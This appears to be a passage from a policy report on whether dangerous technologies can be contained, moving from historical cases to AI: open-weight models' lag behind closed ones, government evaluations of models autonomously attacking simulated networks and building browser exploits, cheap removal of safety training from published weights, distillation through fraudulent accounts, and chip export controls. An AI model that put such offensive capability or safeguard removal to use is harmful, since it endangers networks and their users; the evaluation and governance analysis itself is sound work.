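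The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention almost from the start. It signed in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes, as part of a weapons effort that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

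Trager argues that the convention matters even though states have violated it, including one superpower that secretly ignored it for about twenty years. His reason is that governments rarely claim to have such weapons and scientists cannot admit to working on them. By his account, Syria was the only state that had recently claimed to have any. He concedes that nobody can know what states would have built without the convention.

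He also says it succeeded partly because some powerful countries thought biological weapons were less effective than weapons they already had. They therefore gave up little and did not insist on checking whether their rivals complied. Advocates of containment cannot count on countries seeing other technologies that way. This explanation also has little bearing on small groups, which have no nuclear arsenals to rely on instead. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and failed partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain.

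### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland gave the first warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only a cut of about half. As evidence of the damage grew and substitutes improved, they tightened it to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poor ones.

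The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals dealt with two problems that have caused other agreements to fail. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out costly. Rich members also paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to substitutes. Every UN member state has joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

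Some people cheated. Smugglers sold CFCs in the United States in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the gases, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. Emissions dropped after the scientists published their findings and Chinese authorities acted. Few technologies are so easy to monitor, since factories that break the rules release gas that scientists can detect in the air.

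Many manufacturers switched to substitutes called hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments had to amend the protocol to reduce these gases as well.

### Gene splicing and gene-edited children

Scientists themselves have also contained a biological technology. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues worried that bacteria carrying such DNA might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer genes. In July 1974 they published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next.

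They replaced the pause with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and many experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside it. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants.

The pause lasted about seven months, and researchers generally seem to have kept to it. There were small lapses under the later rules. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in a carrier that the institutes had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, though most said they would. As experience suggested that the feared hazards were small, the institutes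 relaxed the rules, and by 1982 American patients could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

Asilomar shows that a small group of scientists who depended on the same funders and lost little by waiting could agree to wait for a few months. It is weak evidence that longer restraint would work, because the danger turned out to be mild and nobody had to keep refusing a valuable technology.

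Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, is a longer test of containment. Many countries had already banned it when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from the experiment was born the following year. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans but had not stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime.

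A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. By the end of 2025 nobody had publicly announced another birth from an edited embryo. But so far few people have had a strong reason to break this restraint, because editing embryos is still unsafe and most couples who fear passing on a disease can have a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one. American start-ups began raising money in 2025 to make editing safe enough to use, so people may soon have more to gain from it.

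### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Companies could generally export products only if the keys were short, typically 40 bits, meaning a string of 40 ones and zeros. Such a key has

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by linking about 250 university computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so finding a 128-bit key of the kind sold inside the United States would have taken the same machines about 10²³ years.

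The US government's limits on exporting encryption were an attempt to stop information from crossing a border. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies were soon circulating abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. His supporters then printed the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software. Foreign companies were free to write their own strong encryption, and American firms complained of lost sales. A federal court ruled that source code is a form of speech, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

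While the controls lasted, they left many ordinary users abroad with browsers that had weak encryption. They also did harm that nobody had planned for. Software still supported the weak keys long after the law changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using them.

### Comparing the six cases

| Technology | Producers | Physical choke point | Ease of verification | Strength of demand | Available substitute | Outcome |
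|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states | Strong: plutonium and enriched uranium | Good at declared sites, poor at hidden ones | High in some states, low in most | An ally's protection | Slow spread; no use in war since 1945 |
| Biological weapons | A few states, but many laboratories could try | Weak | Poor | Low among most states | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Nearly universal ban, with large-scale Soviet cheating |
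| CFCs | A limited number of chemical firms | Strong: factories | Very good | High for cooling, low for CFCs as such | Yes, and it improved | Almost complete phase-out |
| Recombinant DNA | A small research community in 1974 | Weak, but few funders | Fair | High | None | Short pause, then regulated spread |
| Heritable genome editing | Few able teams, many fertility clinics | Moderate: clinics | Fair | Low so far | Embryo testing | Three known children by the end of 2025 |
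| Strong encryption | Any good programmer | None | Poor once copies circulate | High | Weak encryption, which few wanted | Controls abandoned in 2000 |

Six hand-picked cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest some patterns. Controls lasted longest on technologies that most people could do without, such as CFCs and biological weapons. Demand for nuclear weapons was strong, but they required a scarce material, which made them much easier to control. Encryption was also in strong demand but required no scarce material, and controls on it lasted less than a decade after a free program began to circulate.

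Trager concludes, more harshly, that arms control generally does not happen when it would limit the power of the powerful. The nuclear case supports him, since the five recognised nuclear states kept their own weapons while asking others not to acquire any. If he is right, the successes in the table came about partly because governments chose what was easiest to give up.

### The technologies nobody remembers

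Suleyman's law also has a problem of definition. It covers "foundational" technologies, and people usually call a technology foundational after it has spread, so the law leaves out any that scientists or governments stopped early.

Ignoring abandoned technologies could make powerful technologies seem more likely to spread than they are, but the size of the error depends heavily on why people abandoned them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that people seriously consider 100 powerful technologies, abandon 40 early and build the other 60, of which 57 spread widely. A historian who looks only at those 60 will conclude that 95% of powerful technologies spread, when the true figure is 57%. But if 30 of the abandoned ones would never have worked, they aren't evidence about restraint, and leaving them out raises the figure to 57 out of 70, or 81%.

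Matthijs Maas, a legal researcher, has tried to recover the missing cases. *Paths Untaken*, his 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, describes American plans for nuclear-powered cruise missiles, Edward Teller's design for a 10,000-megaton bomb, radiological "death dust" weapons that three countries gave up, and a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee cancelled. The count of 31 to 38 nuclear programmes also comes from this essay. Maas has said elsewhere that his full list has about 160 candidates, many of which still need investigation.

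He argues that people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they did not. When people hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it could never have worked. That is true of some projects, but others ended because of cost or a quarrel between departments. He finds only a few cases in which treaties, public opinion or worries about risk decided the matter.

Some of the 160 cases on his list are weak. He includes the flying shuttle, which weavers lacked for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, although poor batteries may explain it better. He also counts a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms that, as Enomoto shows, did not happen. Still, a modest number of genuine cases is enough to reject the claim that attempts to contain technology always fail, and the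 nuclear programmes already supply several.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, describes technologies that were delayed or barely pursued despite their obvious economic value. She points out that American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also mentions human cloning and gene editing, which countries have barely pursued even without an agreement to hold back. Small obstacles can also delay a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace infers that the economic pressure behind technology is weaker than people suppose.

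Her colleagues then looked for cases that would test this properly. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* asks for an actor who could have expected to gain substantially from a technology and held back because of harm that would fall on others. The group has investigated three:

- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments.
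- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it outright. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold.
- **Human challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines already had approval.

AI Impacts' summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, attributes much of the restraint to social norms, especially when regulations back them up. A drug company that had broken the rules by infecting volunteers might have permanently lost its reputation. Regulators also have an incentive to refuse, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but hardly notices when they reject something good. Restraint can also reinforce itself. When countries built fewer reactors, engineers had fewer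 chances to learn how to make them cheap and safe, which made reactors less attractive.

The summary acknowledges its main weakness: it is hard to tell who was tempted. Society might have gained trillions from an earlier vaccine, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have, and giving up a benefit that would mostly have gone to others takes little restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and weapons, but only as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

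These cases also show that restraint is not always wise. Korzekwa, who wrote the summary, thinks current nuclear safety rules are badly mistaken, and delaying a vaccine by a month can lead to many thousands of deaths.

### Where AI and synthetic biology fit

Of the technologies in the table, AI most resembles encryption. Demand for both is enormous, neither has a good substitute, and anyone can copy the finished product. But training a frontier model takes scarce chips, a choke point that encryption never had. Maas names three other conditions that have helped states and companies to hold back: a long and uncertain path to a useful product with nothing to sell along the way, control of the research by a single institution, and public dislike. In 2022 he judged that these conditions were weak or absent for AI. Developers can sell each new model while they work on the next, so they never face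 the long unprofitable stretch that ended some military projects.

Synthetic biology as a general field resembles recombinant DNA after Asilomar, with strong demand and thousands of legitimate users, so it will keep spreading. But engineered pathogens are closer to biological weapons. Few states want them and the taboo is strong, but it is difficult to check whether anyone is making them, and a small group may not care about the taboo. Scientists have the best chance of holding back before a technology exists, as with mirror life, a proposed kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules.

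Leaders of AI companies have often preferred the nuclear comparison. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to think this is a mistake:

- **Generality.** The most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is a weapon, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Most uses of AI are commercial.
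- **Excludability**, meaning how far suppliers can keep others from getting something. A cartel can withhold enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.
- **Continuous value.** Even a crude bomb transforms a state's position, so there is a clear line to defend. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance, at least unless superintelligence gives its first owner a lasting lead.

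The point about generality is the strongest, because the nuclear bargain depended on separating power stations from bombs, and nobody can separate a model's useful skills from its harmful ones as cleanly. The point about chips shows that control would be leaky and temporary, but it should still cause delay. The third point is weaker when the aim is to restrict a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, because that capability has a threshold even if AI in general does not.

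AI Frontiers instead recommends learning from the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for products that many people use. This approach would abandon nonproliferation but keep another part of containment, the standards that have made aircraft both common and safe. It suits harms that a regulator can learn from and correct.

Partial containment would be less useful against a single irreversible disaster. As AI Impacts points out, two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, controls that worked as well as those on nuclear technology would still not be good enough.

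## How fast do AI capabilities spread?

Inspectors can guard against nuclear weapons partly because a bomb still takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, imagines what would happen if engineers kept learning to build one with less. At first governments could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Toner thinks the same would happen with controls on AI.

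A government can try to restrict the frontier, meaning whatever the best current models can do, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage. The best model tends to cost more to build each year, so few organisations can afford it. Once somebody has reached a given level of capability, matching it costs less each year, so a growing number of organisations can afford to do so.

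Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 24 times as many. The Grok figure is speculative, and the largest training run does not always produce the best model. For example, GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored higher on Epoch's index with perhaps an eighth of the compute. But the richest developers have room to keep scaling up. Additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

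Toner says her argument does not apply to the danger that developers will lose control of an AI smarter than they are. People who fear that should watch the frontier. But terrorists and criminals need only a model that is good enough for the attack they have in mind, and it stays good enough however far the frontier advances.

### The cost of catching up

Let C₀ be the cost of reaching a capability for the first time, and let r be the factor by which that cost falls each year. After t years, matching the capability costs

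C(t) = C₀ / r^t.

Suppose the first model with some dangerous skill cost $100 million. If the cost of matching it falls threefold a year, it reaches $1 million after about 4.2 years, since 3^4.2 is roughly 100. If the cost falls tenfold a year, this takes two years. Making the first model more expensive adds little delay. If it had cost $200 million, the $1 million version would arrive seven or eight months later at the threefold rate, and less than four months later at the tenfold rate.

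The real value of r is hard to determine, but one way to estimate it is to compare how much compute was used to train two models of similar ability released at different times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes this possible by putting results from many tests on a single scale. In the version that Epoch AI published in October 2025, Google's Gemma 2 27B, from June 2024, scores about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and took a tenth of the compute to train. A more recent pair gives a similar rate of about elevenfold a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 142 on the ECI, and GLM-4.7, released ten months later by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored slightly higher with less than a seventh of the compute.

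These rates are less certain than they look. The May 2025 version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with an eighth of the compute. That pair alone would imply that the compute needed to reach a given level falls several thousandfold a year, which is absurd. Between DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7, seven months later, the compute did not fall, though the score rose a little. The first developer to reach a level probably uses more compute than necessary, so the early drop partly reflects that excess. A tenfold annual drop may be about right for the first year and too fast after that. The estimates also cover only training runs, and leave out salaries and failed experiments.

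Running a model has become cheaper too. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Such a task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later. The gap was much smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, at $6.12. AISI used advertised prices, which may understate what the Chinese models cost to run. Leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, according to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China.

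The hardware needed for a given capability also shrinks over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. Frontier models will have improved by then, but that doesn't help if the concern is a fixed level of capability.

### Why costs fall

Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from less computation. Much of the recent improvement has come after the main training run, in "post-training", when developers teach an existing base model to reason, write code or use tools. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. The company used the same base model for both, and wrote that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). This makes containment harder, because a base model that looked harmless when its developer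 published it may not stay harmless. Toner worries that somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking.

Chips also improve, so the same training run gets cheaper even if nobody improves the method. Researchers publish many of their methods, so later teams can skip the dead ends. These teams also know that the goal is reachable, which the first team couldn't be sure of.

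The most disputed cause is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Good answers to hard problems are expensive to produce from scratch, but the developer gets them for the price of the requests. Distillation doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so competitors can copy some of a model's abilities even if its weights are perfectly secure.

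Companies routinely and uncontroversially distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over rivals distilling those models without permission. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American frontier models. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

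But a suspicion about one model is not proof, and such quick progress could have other explanations. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a commentary on Chinese laboratories, argues that the simplest one is that Z.ai is very good at building models. The company was founded in 2019, and its researchers have worked on this line of models longer than almost anyone in the industry. Both explanations may be partly right, since distillation would help a skilled team more than an unskilled one. Distillation also explains a short lag better than it would explain a lead, because a model that learns mainly by imitating another will struggle to overtake it.

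### How far open-weight models trail

The formula describes someone who trains a model independently, but most people who want a capability will never do that. They can wait until a well-funded developer publishes a model's weights, and then pay only for the chips to run it. How soon they get the capability depends on how quickly the best open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by checking when closed models reached the scores that the leading open-weight models have now. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 it put the lag at four months, or 8 points, for the period since January.

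Studies of hacking ability mostly find a longer lag. Epoch has a separate index for it. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Epoch's Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in October 2026, scored where closed models had scored six or seven months earlier.

In a July 2026 study, AISI compared models directly by giving each one five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from puzzles for technically minded beginners to problems that normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attacker has to carry out a long chain of steps. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by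 four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It is less confident in the seven-month figure because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 and found that it was about as capable overall as a closed model six months older, and about as good at hacking as a closed model four months older.

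| Evaluator | Date | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
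| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The US and Epoch figures conflict on whether open models are further behind in hacking or in general ability. They come from different tests and models, so a difference of two or three months between them may mean little. Reading the table from top to bottom as a trend would be a mistake. AISI's two figures are the best evidence of change because the same institute measured both, and they show the gap narrowing.

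Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen, and by four to six months on public tests. Public questions leak into training data, and developers tune their models to do well on famous tests. Closed developers do this too, but they have more paying customers to learn from and may rely less on benchmark scores. If that explains the difference, public tests understate how far open models trail on real work. Private tests, however, can overstate the lag, because evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup can make a model perform below its best.

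All these figures compare publicly known models. Developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so open models are further behind the true frontier than the figures show. The figures also give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, which doesn't establish how long today's best closed model will keep its lead. AISI made this point in July, because two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April and no open model had yet matched them.

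AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose weights came out in November, performs about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Claude Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's strongest model by then, but AISI treats it as the closed frontier of June. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held".

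### From first success to open weights

The history of one test illustrates these averages. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". An attacker starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps, from scouting it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

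Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it only to selected defenders. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version had succeeded in six by mid-May.

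Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records one success in ten attempts. A model meant for open release therefore succeeded a little over three months after the first success by any model, and the promised date for its weights was less than four months after that first success.

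| Model | Date | Weights | Complete successes | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 3 in 10 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 1 in 10 | 17 |
| Best closed models in the Kimi K3 comparison | Summer 2026 | Closed | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 | 28.5 |

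Ten attempts are too few to detect small differences between models. If Kimi K3 and the first Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap as large as three successes to one would still occur by chance more than half the time. The average number of steps is more informative. By that measure, Kimi K3 was close to Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older that never finished, and the capability had only just begun to spread.

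An attacker may be able to make up for a model's unreliability by making more attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and a model that succeeds seven times in ten needs two. The computing cost of the extra attempts would deter few attackers. AISI estimated that a run on one of its ranges cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 22 runs would cost about $1,000. But "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Reliability matters far more in a monitored network, where the first failed attempt may end the attack.

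Kimi K3 was also much weaker at a related skill, turning known flaws into working attacks. The institutes tested it on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, which is running code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

That gap did not last long either. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks without human help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model to do so five months earlier. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but other evidence supports their finding. In an October test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used published fixes for the Firefox browser to identify the underlying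 flaws, and built working attacks on six versions before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

### Copies that nobody can recall

AISI points out that once a model's weights are public, the developer permanently loses the power to monitor, restrict or withdraw it. The developer can delete its own copy or change the licence, but neither affects the copies on other people's machines. A published model initially keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but AISI calls such training easily reversible, and the House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing a leading model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of compute. Suleyman was therefore too optimistic in thinking that undoing this training took real expertise.

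A developer must therefore take precautions before release. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. This step may have made the model less dangerous, but it still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. Hacking draws on general skill at programming and planning, which no developer wants to remove.

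Open-weight models also spread because they are useful. The benefits AISI lists include privacy, low cost, and the fact that no supplier can change or withdraw them. Chinese developers make the best ones, and many American companies have adopted them. Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives spent seven months investigating three of these companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

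According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models.

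The chairmen compare this to the case of Huawei. American carriers kept buying its cheap telephone equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen argue that AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that shows no sign of the model's origin. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model, its hardest case, could take six months.

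The report is partly a case for building American alternatives, and it combines several concerns, including Chinese influence, commercial dependence and crime, though an Airbnb assistant that answers guests' questions doesn't endanger anyone's network. Containment would be difficult because a government would struggle even to count the copies of a published model, let alone withdraw them. Replacing Chinese models with American open-weight ones would reduce dependence on China, but criminals could download those too.

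Criminals already use open models. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a free hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, which could slow the spread of future models but would not affect copies already abroad.

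## Can AI be held back through chips and model weights?

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so a government that wants to hold AI back has to act earlier, by controlling the chips developers need or weights that are still secret. Chips look like the better target because they are physical objects, a frontier training run takes tens of thousands of them, and very few companies can make them.

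### Who makes the chips

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use it. ASML also sells most of the older deep-ultraviolet machines, and Nikon and Canon of Japan sell the rest.

TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. According to the research firm TrendForce, it took 71% of contract chip-making revenue in the third quarter of 2025, while Samsung took 7% and SMIC, the largest Chinese manufacturer, took 5%. AI chips also need fast memory stacked beside the processor, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

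Chip design is less concentrated than chip manufacturing. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided a little over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google and Amazon design most of the rest, largely for their own data centres. But Nvidia's rivals mostly depend on TSMC too, so a government that can influence TSMC and ASML can influence all of these designers.

Most of the supply chain for advanced chips lies outside the United States. The US government can still restrict it because it claims legal authority over foreign products that depend on American technology, and because allies have cooperated. The Dutch government, for example, has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

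China is trying to build the missing stages itself. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips with deep-ultraviolet machines, which takes more printing steps and spoils more chips than using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a state-backed Chinese team had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, ASML's monopoly will be a choke point for years but not decades.

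### What the export controls forbid

The US Commerce Department first restricted AI chips broadly in October 2022. A year later it adopted its current main measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

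990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The basic limit for sales to China without a licence was 4,800. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, that scored about 2,400.

The rules then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. It had halted AI chip exports to China in April, but cleared Nvidia to resume H20 sales three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

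The US government still considers sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case but does not allow sales of Blackwell, the next generation, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 in China, though it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

Until recently the controls left a large gap, because a Chinese company could rent chips in another country without importing any. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains a rule meant to close this gap, which took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American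 arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, and linked data centres count as one. That threshold equals about 760 chips as fast as the H200. At 40% of their top speed, which is typical for training, these chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need about two years to repeat GPT-4's training run and more than fifty to repeat Grok 4's. The limit is therefore high enough for ordinary business use but too low for training a frontier model.

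### What the controls have done to China

Export controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI researchers found that about 75% of the AI supercomputer capacity in their data was in the United States and 15% was in China, although the data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the AI chips Huawei made in 2025 would together have about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's, and he expected that percentage to fall.

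Leaders of Chinese laboratories have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years.

Yet the best Chinese open-weight models trail American closed models by only a few months. A company with fewer chips can concentrate them on one training run, improve its methods or train on a rival's outputs. It has more trouble running many experiments at once or serving hundreds of millions of customers. The chip controls have probably limited how much AI China can use more than the quality of its best models. Nobody can observe how good those models would have been without the controls, so a short lag doesn't prove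 the controls failed.

### Smuggling

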